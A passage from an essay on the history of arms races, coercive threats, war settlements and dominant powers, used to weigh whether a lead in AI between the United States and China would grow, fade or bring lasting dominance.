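The balance lasted until 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Huntington blames the groups that took control of Japan in the early 1930s and found inferiority unacceptable, not the unequal ratio itself, which earlier Japanese governments had accepted. A settlement can therefore fail without any shift in military strength if new leaders want different things. The treaty was also easy to reverse, since every member still had shipyards and naval engineers.

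The next race between the United States and Japan ended at Pearl Harbor in 1941. The Americans had begun to build a navy large enough for two oceans, which would have ended Japan's superiority in the western Pacific. Huntington thinks the Japanese attack was, to some extent, a preventive war.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was an unusually clear lead. Huntington attributes it to the previous war, in which the United States had developed the weapon before the new rivalry began. The arsenal was small at first, with only about ten bombs in 1946.

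The United States tried to turn its lead into a permanent agreement. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first. Each side asked the other to take the first risk, but the American risk was smaller because its scientists would still know how to build a bomb if the plan collapsed. Huntington says the Soviet government naturally described the plan as a way to stop it from getting its own bomb.

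A small but vocal group of Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before that happened, but the government refused. In April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet test, President Truman's advisers considered a preventive war in NSC 68, a secret strategy paper. They rejected it partly on moral grounds, but they also doubted that it would work because, as later with Iran, the United States could do great damage without being able to control what followed. Atomic strikes alone would probably not force a surrender, and Soviet troops might still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

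Spies inside the American project had helped the designers of the Soviet bomb. Huntington saw the Soviet success as typical, because scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. He noted that the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb only ten months after the United States. But that device had a more limited design, and the Soviet Union did not test the far more powerful two-stage type until November 1955, three years after the United States. Technical leads in this race closed, though not always as fast as Huntington believed.

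### The secret biological programme

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature, and it took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, though they may study them for defence and medicine. The convention has no routine inspections.

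The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 told Western governments much more about the programme. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had broken the convention.

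The Soviet Union probably led in this field for most of that time, but the lead brought it little political advantage, because a government cannot threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. The Soviet Union may have been keeping the weapons for a major war. Exposure and the collapse of the Soviet state did more to end the open violation than anything in the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived and now has more than 180 members. On paper, it is one of the most durable arms agreements ever made, but one of its main sponsors was racing in secret for about seventeen years. The Washington treaty was easier to trust because navies could count one another's battleships. A biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, so it is as hard to judge from outside as an AI data centre.

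### New START and what followed

The nuclear arms race continued for decades after the United States lost its monopoly. The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit it by agreement in the 1970s, and the United States and Russia signed the last of these treaties, New START, in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, and provided for inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

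President Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a time. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) in *Садитесь, тройка!*, the United States was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. Reports differ on whether an informal arrangement replaced the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant wrote that for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no treaty on the size of their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no talks about a new agreement. A few Cold War agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remained in force.

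The main obstacle to a new agreement is the number of countries involved. Washington wants to include China, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, says that Russia cannot ignore the British and French weapons. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. Two rivals can settle on equality, as the United States and Russia did, but three cannot if one wants as many weapons as the other two combined and each of those two wants as many as it has.

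Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### Which endings lasted

Seven of the races on Huntington's list ended without war, but in four of them the same countries later raced again or fought. Britain and France resumed their naval race in 1884, after their navies had stayed at the old ratio for nearly twenty years. Germany and France began another race in 1911. Britain and Germany went to war two years after their race slackened, and the United States and Japan were racing again twelve years after the Washington treaty.

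In the other three races, the dispute behind the race had ended or lost its importance. Britain became friendly with France and Russia once it had more to fear from Germany, and its naval rivalry with the United States also ended because of more dangerous threats. Argentina and Chile had armed against each other over their border until neither could afford to continue. In 1901 Chile's president told an American diplomat that his country must either use its weapons or reduce them. The next year the two countries limited their navies and sent their remaining border disputes to arbitration.

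None of the leaders in these cases turned a technical advantage into lasting control over its main rival. France had the better ironclads for a few years, and the United States had the only atomic bombs. Both lost their lead without using it to attack their rival. Britain kept its lead at sea by outbuilding every challenger, but its navy could not stop Germany from marching through Belgium in 1914.

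The choice of cases could make races seem more or less dangerous than they are. Historians study the races before the two world wars because of the wars, while few people outside South America remember the agreement of 1902. Huntington's list also omits rivals who considered racing and decided not to, so it cannot be used to estimate how often restraint works. The nuclear race, on the other hand, may make races seem safer than they are. It passed through several crises without a nuclear war, but a single case cannot show how likely that outcome was.

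## How often do threats by the stronger side work?

A state with a large technical lead in AI can try to dominate its rivals by threatening them instead of going to war. But between 1918 and 2001, states that made explicit military threats got everything they demanded only about two times in five. Those that outspent their targets on arms did worse than the rest.

### Deterrence and compellence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling divided coercive threats by their purpose. *Deterrence* aims to keep another party from acting, as when the United States warns China not to invade Taiwan. *Compellence* aims to make the other party change what it is doing or give up something it has, as an American demand that China shut down its largest data centre would. China could heed the warning about Taiwan and deny that it ever planned to invade, but if it shut down the data centre,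 everyone could see that it had given in.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects several explanations of why compellence should be harder than deterrence. Schelling thought compellent threats were less believable because the side making the demand also has to make the first move. China could keep the data centre running, and the United States would then have to decide whether to start a fight. Robert Art stressed the humiliation of giving way, and some psychologists point out that people are especially reluctant to lose what they already have. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands, whereas heeding a deterrent threat does not.

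If Posen is right, the stronger side must pair its threat with a promise not to punish a target that complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion works only if the target believes both the threat and the promise. A government that expects to be attacked either way has little reason to give up its data centre.

Threats meant to deter can be hard to tell apart from threats meant to compel. In the 1950s American officials thought they were deterring China from attacking Taiwan, but Chinese leaders thought the Americans were forcing them to accept the division of their country. A demand to halt a training run that had already begun could cause a similar argument over who was changing the status quo.

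### The record of military threats

Sechser assembled 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another make some material change and threatened force if it refused. He excluded warnings against future steps, such as China's warning to the United States in 1950 not to enter North Korea. He also excluded threats between countries already at war, and cases in which a state seized something and then told the owner to accept the loss. He kept threats that may have been bluffs, because the target could not have known at the time.

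The targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases:

| Cases | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger had higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger had lower military spending than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
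| Challenger mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Partial concessions count as failures here. Two earlier studies of threats meant to deter attacks on other states found success rates of 59 and 50 per cent. Sechser considers the comparison tentative, because governments may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. A deterrent threat can also appear to succeed when nobody intended to attack.

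The figures for shows of force fit the argument that costly signals are easier to believe than words. But governments are also more likely to mobilise when they care a lot about the dispute, so the troop movements may not have caused all of the difference.

A state whose threat fails can still get what it wants by force. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies then drove its army out after six weeks of combat. But the low success rate of threats means that strong states often have to fight for what they want, which threats are meant to avoid.

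Limited force has a mixed record too. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape argued that bombing civilians rarely makes a government give in, and that air power coerces best when it leaves the enemy's army unable to carry out its strategy. In his account, American bombing of North Vietnam failed in the 1960s, when the guerrilla war in the South needed few supplies, but worked better in 1972, when the North's conventional offensive depended on fuel and ammunition. If the same holds for AI, a system that could disable a rival's air defences would be more useful for coercion than one that could black out its cities.

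### Do nuclear weapons help?

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that gives its owner overwhelming destructive power. Sechser found only six cases in which a nuclear-armed state made a fully successful threat against a state without nuclear weapons. The threatening state plausibly invoked its nuclear weapons in only one of them, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956.

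Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, offer two reasons for this poor record. Nuclear weapons are useless for seizing a province intact, so the target need not fear losing it that way. Using one would also hurt the attacker far more than winning most disputes would help it. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of a later book, they add that a challenger's survival is rarely at stake when it tries to coerce a target, so its nuclear threats are hard to believe.

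Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, defends the opposite view. He studied twenty crises between nuclear-armed states and found that states with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for states with the smaller arsenal. In some crises neither side achieved its goals.

The results differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted explicit demands, including those made to countries without nuclear weapons. Kroenig counted serious confrontations between nuclear powers, whether or not anyone had made a demand. In 1964, the United States helped fly Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-supported rebels. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, and Kroenig recorded an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann object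 that the United States had demanded nothing and the Soviet Union had conceded nothing. Kroenig replies that researchers cannot reliably separate compellence from deterrence. Even the Cuban missile crisis could count as either, depending on whether the status quo was the situation before or after the missiles arrived.

Kroenig also disagrees with Sechser and Fuhrmann about how to count. His twenty crises yield 52 observations because he records an outcome for each participant. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare this to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. Kroenig says he needs separate outcomes because both sides can fail, and that states with nuclear superiority still succeed more often if he counts each crisis once. At least one state with nuclear superiority reached its goals in 55 per cent of the crises, and at least one with an inferior arsenal did so in 20 per cent.

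Allies also make it harder to judge which side is stronger. The Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin crisis of 1961 although the United States had more nuclear weapons. But Kroenig's method produced four observations in which the Soviet Union was the superior power, because he compared its arsenal separately with those of Britain and France. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that the advantage of superiority disappeared once they accounted for alliances. Kroenig considers their correction unreasonable because allies do not always act together. At Suez, for example, the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw. He also reports that his main findings held when he removed states under another power's nuclear protection.

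Sechser and Fuhrmann have the better evidence on whether nuclear weapons can extract concessions, because cases like Congo do not test that. A larger arsenal may help in other ways, but Kroenig's twenty crises are too few to settle the question. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear superiority mainly helps a state with weak conventional forces when it is the target of coercion. Such a state often threatens to escalate only as a last resort, and the adversary, feeling inferior, believes the threat. If so, nuclear superiority helps a state resist demands more than it helps enforce its own demands.

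### Why weak states refuse

A government that yields to one threat may seem easier to coerce the next time. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a challenger could make up for this by demanding less or by offering something in return. But military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation, so they compensate the target too little and the target refuses.

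Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, shows that a weak target will concede less if it may face a second dispute. In the earlier example, the challenger did not know whether war would cost the target 10 or 30. In a single dispute, a target with costs of 30 would give up as much as 80 of the 100 at stake. If there is an even chance of another dispute over an equally valuable prize, that target will refuse any demand above 70, because fighting now can convince the challenger that the target's costs are only 10. The challenger will then demand 60 instead of 80 in the next dispute.

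A stronger challenger also has more reason to risk refusal. In the single dispute, a challenger that would lose 10 by fighting does best to demand 80 only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below one half. If better weapons cut that loss to zero, demanding 80 would be best as long as that chance was below two thirds. More of a strong state's threats may therefore fail, even if it makes no mistakes. By contrast, a challenger that knows its target is determined will ask for less and is more likely to get it.

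The Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 illustrate both problems. Stalin wanted a naval base, the islands, and a new border near Leningrad. His negotiators pointed to places on a map and asked whether the Finns might part with one or another, but the Finns would not bargain that way. Stalin softened his terms at several points but stayed close to his original position because he did not think the Finns would dare to fight. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland then had to give up more land than Stalin had first demanded, so both governments might have done better with a compromise.

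Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a state that can easily punish others has less to stop it from returning with new demands. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, and the results supported their theory. But ordinary citizens may not react as a government would in a real crisis. The researchers advise powerful states to build a reputation for restraint, but this takes time that the sudden winner of a technological race might not have.

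Fighting for a reputation can also backfire. Treisman (2004) modelled a government with limited resources that faces more than one potential challenger. Fighting the first to prove its resolve may weaken the government so much that the second attacks. Reputation is therefore a better reason to resist when the target would have enough strength left for another fight.

### Demands that are too dangerous to accept

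Some demands are dangerous to accept even if the challenger never makes another. In the introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War*, the political scientist Phil Haun observes that in theory the United States should choose coercion only when it expects the target to give in, but in practice policy makers often mismatch their threats and demands, asking for concessions that would put the target's survival at risk. In March 2003, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. A ruler has little reason not to fight if he expects to lose his power, and perhaps his life, by complying.

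Rulers do sometimes give up power when threatened. Sechser counts six successful threats by nuclear-armed states, including the American pressure that removed the Trujillo regime from power in the Dominican Republic in 1961. Haiti's military rulers agreed to step down in 1994 when American troops were already on their way, and their leader went into exile in Panama. Such threats may work better when rulers can expect to be safe after giving up power.

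Giving in to a threat is rational only if a country expects to keep what it has left. A country cannot go into exile as a leader can, and handing over its best models and chips would weaken it against the next demand. A much stronger AI could make its owner's threats more frightening and reduce the owner's losses in a war, but neither would show a rival where the demands would end.

### The threats nobody had to make

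The record of threats may greatly understate the influence of strong states, because the easiest targets give in before anyone threatens them. Suppose a dominant state wants something from each of 100 smaller countries. Eighty comply as soon as its ambassador raises the matter. It threatens the other twenty, and seven of them give in. Its threats succeed 35 per cent of the time, but it gets its way with 87 of the 100 countries.

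This kind of distortion is called a *selection effect*, and it could also explain why weak challengers seem to do well. A weak state cannot sustain many wars, so it may make threats only when it is fairly sure they will work. Fearon showed that selection can also make alliances look useless for deterrence, because an attacker that challenges a country despite its well-known allies is likely to be unusually determined.

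Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both sides in the dispute over nuclear coercion neglected the fact that governments usually know something about each other's arsenals and take them into account before starting a crisis. They therefore expect a large nuclear advantage to affect the outcome mainly when governments did not account for it beforehand. They find that nuclear compellence has worked 30 per cent of the time.

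Sechser's data reduce the bias somewhat, because he included threats that brought immediate compliance, which other collections of crises may miss. But he had to leave out unspoken demands that everyone understood. His 41 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often strong states get their way. It better indicates how often threats work once a target has held out long enough to receive an open one.

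An AI leader might never need to threaten a small country that rented all its computing power from the leader's companies. The United States and China are much more likely to hold out against each other's threats. Direct evidence on such cases is scarce, since only 20 of the 242 challenger-target pairs in Sechser's data consisted of two major powers.

### When the target cannot resist

These explanations for refusal assume that the target can inflict losses on the challenger. If the challenger were certain to win without losses, the target would gain nothing by refusing. A reputation for toughness would be useless, because the challenger would have no reason to care how tough the target was. Giving way would also be rational without an assurance, since the target would lose at least as much by fighting.

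The Baltic states were close to this position in 1939. That autumn the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Their governments had little hope of defending themselves and accepted. In June 1940 the Soviet Union issued new ultimatums and sent in more troops, and by August it had annexed all three countries. Soviet rule lasted until 1991, except for a few years of German occupation. Finland fought the Soviet Union and lost territory, but it remained independent.

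The Baltic governments gave in without a reliable assurance against further demands, and more demands soon followed, as Posen's argument predicts. An AI leader could dominate other countries in the same way if it could take away their means of resistance. For a rival such as China or the United States, those means include nuclear weapons.

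## Does peace last longer after victory or after a negotiated deal?

Political scientists who measured how long peace lasted after wars and smaller disputes found that it generally lasted longer when one side won and dictated the terms than when the two sides negotiated. The difference is hard to interpret because victories and deals tend to end different kinds of war. Lasting peace with one defeated enemy also doesn't mean that the victor will stay dominant, as some of history's most complete conquests fell apart within a generation.

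### Wars between states

Most researchers in this field use *hazard analysis*, which estimates the risk that peace will fail at a given moment if it has lasted until then. In *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict* (2003), Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush applied it to military disputes between states from 1816 to 1992, many of which never became wars. Peace lasted longer after an imposed settlement, in which one side dictates the terms, than after a negotiated one.

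Their explanation is that after an imposed settlement, only the loser wants to change the terms, so only the loser has to be deterred from fighting. After a compromise, both sides have given something up, and either may try to get it back. If the United States and China agreed to limit their data centres, each might be tempted to exceed the limit. If the United States instead forced a limit on China alone, only China would have a limit to break, though it would resent the arrangement more.

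Some settlements classed as "negotiated" may have involved little real agreement. According to a research proposal on Grantome, a database of grants, earlier studies recorded whether the two sides had negotiated but not whether they had agreed on anything substantial. *From conflict to cooperation*, a University of Missouri study, finds that negotiated settlements prevent renewed conflict more effectively than imposed ones when the former enemies go on to form an alliance. *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (Quackenbush and Venteicher, 2008) notes that later disputes between the same two countries tend to be more severe, so the consequences of a failed settlement can be serious.

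Suzanne Werner's *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) compared three reasons why former enemies might fight again: the settlement had left some issues open, nobody enforced it, or one side now wanted better terms. Her results favoured the third, since peace was more likely to fail when the balance of power had changed after the war, as Powell's theory of shifting power would predict. Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 because it could not keep fighting, and began to break the treaty openly once it had rearmed. A deal that reflected a one-year lead in AI would face similar pressure if the lead disappeared.

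Better terms may still help. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 and found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. She measured strength by provisions such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions to handle disputes. These make a surprise attack harder and help to stop an accident from growing into a war. Governments might sign strong agreements mainly when they already expect peace, but the result held after she controlled for how decisive the victory was, how costly the war was, and other factors that affect the chances of peace.

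In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement made almost no difference to how long peace lasted. Werner and Amy Yuen had also found little effect in 2005, using data closer to Fortna's. They found that ceasefires were fragile when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop before the fighting had shown who was likely to win. A weak effect could mean that strong provisions do little, or that governments use them where peace is hardest to keep. Either way, the evidence gives little reason to think that a well-written agreement can restrain a country that has become much stronger since signing it.

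### Replacing the loser's government

Some victors install a new government in the defeated state to try to keep it from seeking revenge. This is called *foreign-imposed regime change*. H-Diplo, a review forum for diplomatic history, describes Catholic and Protestant states imposing regimes on one another between 1520 and 1690, and monarchies and republics doing the same from 1770 to 1850.

Lo and colleagues found that peace between former enemies lasted longer when the war had ended in regime change. The effect faded over time if the victor had installed a puppet, but not if it had installed a democracy. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* cites the best-known successes, Germany, Italy and Japan after 1945, as evidence that regime change removes military threats from other states.

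These were also some of the most complete defeats of modern times. A victor that can choose the loser's government has usually destroyed the loser's army and occupied its territory, so the loser's weakness may explain some of the peace that follows. Fear of the Soviet Union also gave West Germany and Japan a strong reason to stay close to their former enemies.

In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), which covers two centuries of regime change, Alexander Downes found that imposing a new government on a defeated country made civil war there more likely over the next ten years. Imposed leaders were also more likely to lose power violently, and relations between the two countries generally did not improve. Downes offers two explanations. An invasion can scatter the old army, leaving the country full of armed men without pay or prospects. The new leader must also satisfy both a foreign sponsor and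 the local population, who often want opposite things.

Iraq can support both conclusions. After the 2003 invasion, the United States disbanded the Iraqi army, and a long insurgency and civil war followed. But Iraq and the United States did not go to war again in the next two decades. By the measure that Lo and colleagues used, this would count as a lasting peace, although many thousands of Iraqis died during it. In any case, nuclear weapons would make an invasion like this very hard to carry out against China or the United States.

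### Civil wars

Civil wars are a useful comparison for AI races, even though they are not fought between states, because the loser usually has to live under the winner's government. The loser of an AI race might be in a similar position if its rival gained a decisive strategic advantage. *Civil war termination* (2013) repeats Paul Pillar's often-cited estimate that two thirds of civil wars end in victory, while two thirds of interstate wars end in negotiated settlements.

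Wagner argued in 1993 that power-sharing governments are fragile because each faction keeps the means to start fighting again, whereas a victory destroys the loser's organisation. In *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (1995), Licklider tested this on 91 civil wars. The data generally supported Wagner, but only for wars over identity, such as ethnicity or religion. In those wars, acts of genocide were also more likely after a military victory. Peace can therefore last partly because the victor has killed many of the people who might have challenged it.

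In *Ending Civil Wars*, Toft (2010) examined 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007. The table below shows some of her results beside figures from IDOS (2015), a German development research institute, which measured how often peace lasted for ten years. The last column converts those figures into failure rates.

| How the war ended | War later resumed (Toft) | Peace failed within ten years (IDOS) |
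|---|---|---|
| Victory | 10 of 81 (12%) | 39% |
| Negotiated settlement | 5 of 23 (22%) | 52% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 4 of 13 (31%) | 53% |
| Unclear ending | not counted | 69% |

In both sets of figures, peace fails less often after victory than after a negotiated deal, although it fails far more often in the second set. Toft included only wars averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so smaller conflicts that restart may account for part of the difference.

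Toft also found that war resumed less often after rebels won (2 of 33 wars, or 6 per cent) than after governments won (8 of 48, or 17 per cent). She argues that victorious rebels have an army strong enough to punish resistance but also need to win support at home and abroad, so they offer people benefits as well as threats. Negotiated settlements usually promise benefits but lack a credible punishment for whoever breaks them. *Rethinking Rebellions*, a Belfer Center summary of her research, recommends paying more attention to reforming armies and police forces during negotiations, rather than simply backing the rebels.

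The case for victory depends on a small number of failures. If two of the five failed negotiated settlements had held, their failure rate would have been 13 per cent, about the same as for victories. Toft's statistical model still shows a significantly lower risk after victory when it controls for deaths, territory and identity. But the wars that ended in negotiation had lasted more than fourteen years on average, including any renewed fighting, compared with less than six for those that ended in victory. Rivals who fight for a decade without either side winning may be more likely to fight again, whatever they sign. On the other hand, two thirds of the negotiated settlements dated from the 1990s, so they had had less time to fail than most of the victories.

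According to *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017), Fortna reached a different conclusion about civil wars. She found that the way a war ended had no significant effect on whether peace survived, but that the presence of United Nations peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by about half between the end of the Cold War and 1999. Deals may therefore need outside help more than victories do, and the United States and China have no enforcer to provide it.

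### Does one power usually take over?

A leader in AI would have to deal with many other states at once, but most of the studies above follow pairs of former enemies or single countries. According to *balance-of-power theory*, states combine against any state in their system that threatens to dominate the rest. Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth tested this theory in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), a collection of case studies including the ancient Near East, India, China and the Mediterranean.

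Balancing often failed, and one state came to dominate its system roughly as often as several states remained in balance. Threatened states hoped others would do the fighting, disagreed about who was most dangerous, or made separate deals with the conqueror. Difficulty governing conquered territory, or new competitors arriving from outside the system, often stopped a rising power.

Assyria, a kingdom in what is now northern Iraq, dominated the Near East for more than a century from the 740s BC. Its neighbours rarely managed to act together. Babylonia rebelled in 626 BC, and the Medes, a people from the Iranian highlands, later joined the war. Together they destroyed the Assyrian capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC.

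A dominant power may be able to last longer today than the ancient record suggests. Ancient state systems covered only part of the world, and strong states could develop outside them almost unnoticed. The modern system covers the whole world, so any new challenger has to come from within it, where the leader can watch it grow. But nuclear weapons, which ancient powers didn't face, could make dominance harder to keep.

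### Qin, Han and divided Europe

China is the clearest case of one state conquering all its rivals. During the Warring States period, seven major kingdoms fought over the country. Qin, in the west, began as one of the weaker ones but conquered the other six. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), Victoria Tin-bor Hui asks why Qin succeeded when no European state did.

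Hui attributes Qin's success to reform and ruthless strategy. From 356 BC the minister Shang Yang registered households, conscripted peasants, and gave land and rank to soldiers who killed enemies. Other kingdoms made similar reforms, but less thoroughly. Qin also bribed its rivals' officials and made separate deals that broke up alliances against it. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the six remaining kingdoms one after another.

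European rulers such as Charles V and Louis XIV also wanted to dominate their neighbours, but they often hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. These methods produced armies quickly but later weakened the state. Hui does not think Europe had to stay divided. Napoleon came much closer to dominating it than his predecessors by using mass conscription, but by then his enemies were also strong states and could copy some of his methods. Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), gives more weight to geography, since mountains and seas separate many of Europe's most populous regions. Reform alone may therefore not have been enough for one state to unify Europe as Qin unified China.

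Qin's empire collapsed about fifteen years after it unified China. The first emperor died in 210 BC. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, two officials then forged a letter that drove his eldest son to suicide and put a younger son on the throne. The next year a group of conscripts, delayed by rain and facing execution for arriving late, began a revolt that spread across the country. The forced labour and harsh collective punishment that had helped win the war gave many people little reason to defend the government.

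The Han dynasty took power in 202 BC and lasted until AD 220, apart from an interruption of about fifteen years. It held roughly the same territory as Qin and kept much of its administration, but reduced taxes and softened punishments. It gave relatives and allies their own kingdoms at first, then gradually took back control. The Han also benefited from Qin's violence, because Qin had already abolished the rival kingdoms and attempts to revive them had failed. After the Han fell, China went through long periods of division before another dynasty reunited it in 589.

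### Is a world with one dominant power peaceful?

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States became the only superpower, and many scholars expected other states to combine against it soon. Wohlforth argued instead, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), that the United States was so far ahead in wealth, technology and military strength combined that no other state could hope to win a contest for first place. Great powers would therefore have less reason to fight one another. The possible challengers were also close neighbours in Europe and Asia, so if a country such as China armed against the distant United States, it would alarm Japan and India first.

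Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that peace between great powers is only one kind of peace. The United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. A small state that opposes the only superpower has no other great power to protect it, so it may try to build nuclear weapons, and the superpower may attack to stop it. Monteiro expects such wars whether the superpower wants to change the existing order or defend it. The superpower can avoid many of these wars by withdrawing from a region, but then small states there may fight each other.

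The two arguments are mostly compatible. Wohlforth was right that no great-power war followed, though nuclear weapons might have prevented one anyway. He cautiously suggested that American dominance could last as long as the Cold War rivalry, about four decades, if the United States acted wisely. By 2026, Segal was describing the AI world as bipolar. A country that led in AI and was safe from every great power could still spend much of its time fighting states such as Iran.

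In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argues that a leading state can make its position last by limiting its own power. After a major war, weaker states fear that the victor will either dominate or abandon them. If the victor joins institutions that give them a say and make its behaviour more predictable, they have less reason to resist. The victor gives up some immediate gains in return for an order that is easier to maintain and may survive the victor's decline.

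Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. In 1815 Britain and its allies agreed to consult one another and brought defeated France back into their councils, and Europe avoided a general war for decades. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, but the US Senate refused to let the country join. After 1945 the United States tied itself to Western Europe and Japan through alliances and economic institutions, most of which outlived the Cold War.

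Critics such as Randall Schweller doubt that institutions can bind a state strong enough to ignore them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN Security Council authorisation and despite objections from close allies. Fear of the Soviet Union also gave the Western allies a strong reason to cooperate, so it is unclear from the settlement of 1945 how much restraint achieved by itself. But if Cebul and colleagues are right about assurances, the AI dominance the White House wants would make American promises of restraint more necessary but less convincing.

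### What ended earlier dominance

Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) made *overstretch* the best-known explanation of decline. In this explanation, a leading state takes on more commitments than its economy can support, and its military spending then reduces the growth its strength depends on. Spain had the richest silver mines in the world in the sixteenth century, but its wars cost more than the mines brought in. Philip II stopped paying his creditors several times while trying to suppress a revolt in the Netherlands.

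Fights over succession broke up empires that no enemy could defeat. When the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the throne, and the largest land empire in history split into separate states. Alexander the Great's generals similarly divided his conquests after he died in 323 BC. An institution can outlast its founder more easily than a personal empire can, but people with different aims may still take control of it, as happened with Japan's government in the 1930s.

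Revolt is most dangerous to a government when its soldiers and officials stop obeying, a weakness that AI might remove. A revolt can usually succeed without matching an empire's whole strength if it makes one province too hard to hold or starts when the government is busy elsewhere. The Soviet Union still had an enormous army when it lost the Baltic states in 1991, but its leaders were divided and unwilling to use enough force to keep them.

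An outside rival can defeat a dominant power by allying with local peoples who resent it. The Aztecs dominated central Mexico when Hernán Cortés landed with a few hundred Spaniards in 1519. The Spanish had steel weapons and horses, but they took the capital two years later with the help of many thousands of indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, which the Aztecs had never conquered. Smallpox had also killed a large part of the city's population.

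A leader can also lose its advantage without losing a war, because others learn to use its technology. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), treats this diffusion as one of the main reasons dominant states decline. Britain tried to protect its textile technology by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of many machines. Samuel Slater memorized the designs, left for America in 1789 and soon helped build a cotton mill in Rhode Island. Britain lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last export controls on machinery in 1843. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23 per cent in 1880 to 14 per cent in 1913, while the American share rose from 15 to 32 per cent. British output kept growing throughout that period, but more slowly than output in the countries that had learned from Britain.

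## Does a lead in AI grow or fade?

Britain's lead in textiles faded as other countries copied its machines. A lead in AI could fade the same way. It could also grow if better AI helped its owner improve the technology faster than rivals could copy it, or made the owner rich enough to outspend them.

### How a lead could feed on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models a contest between two economies, a leader and a follower. They differ in how good their AI is (the technology gap), how much work they give it (the deployment gap), how many chips, data centres and power stations they have to run it (the hardware gap), and how much other capital they own, such as factories. The leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when feedback between these gaps keeps widening its early lead in income. The term describes wealth, and a leader with this advantage could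 not necessarily force anyone to do anything.

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms and combines them into a gap in income:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

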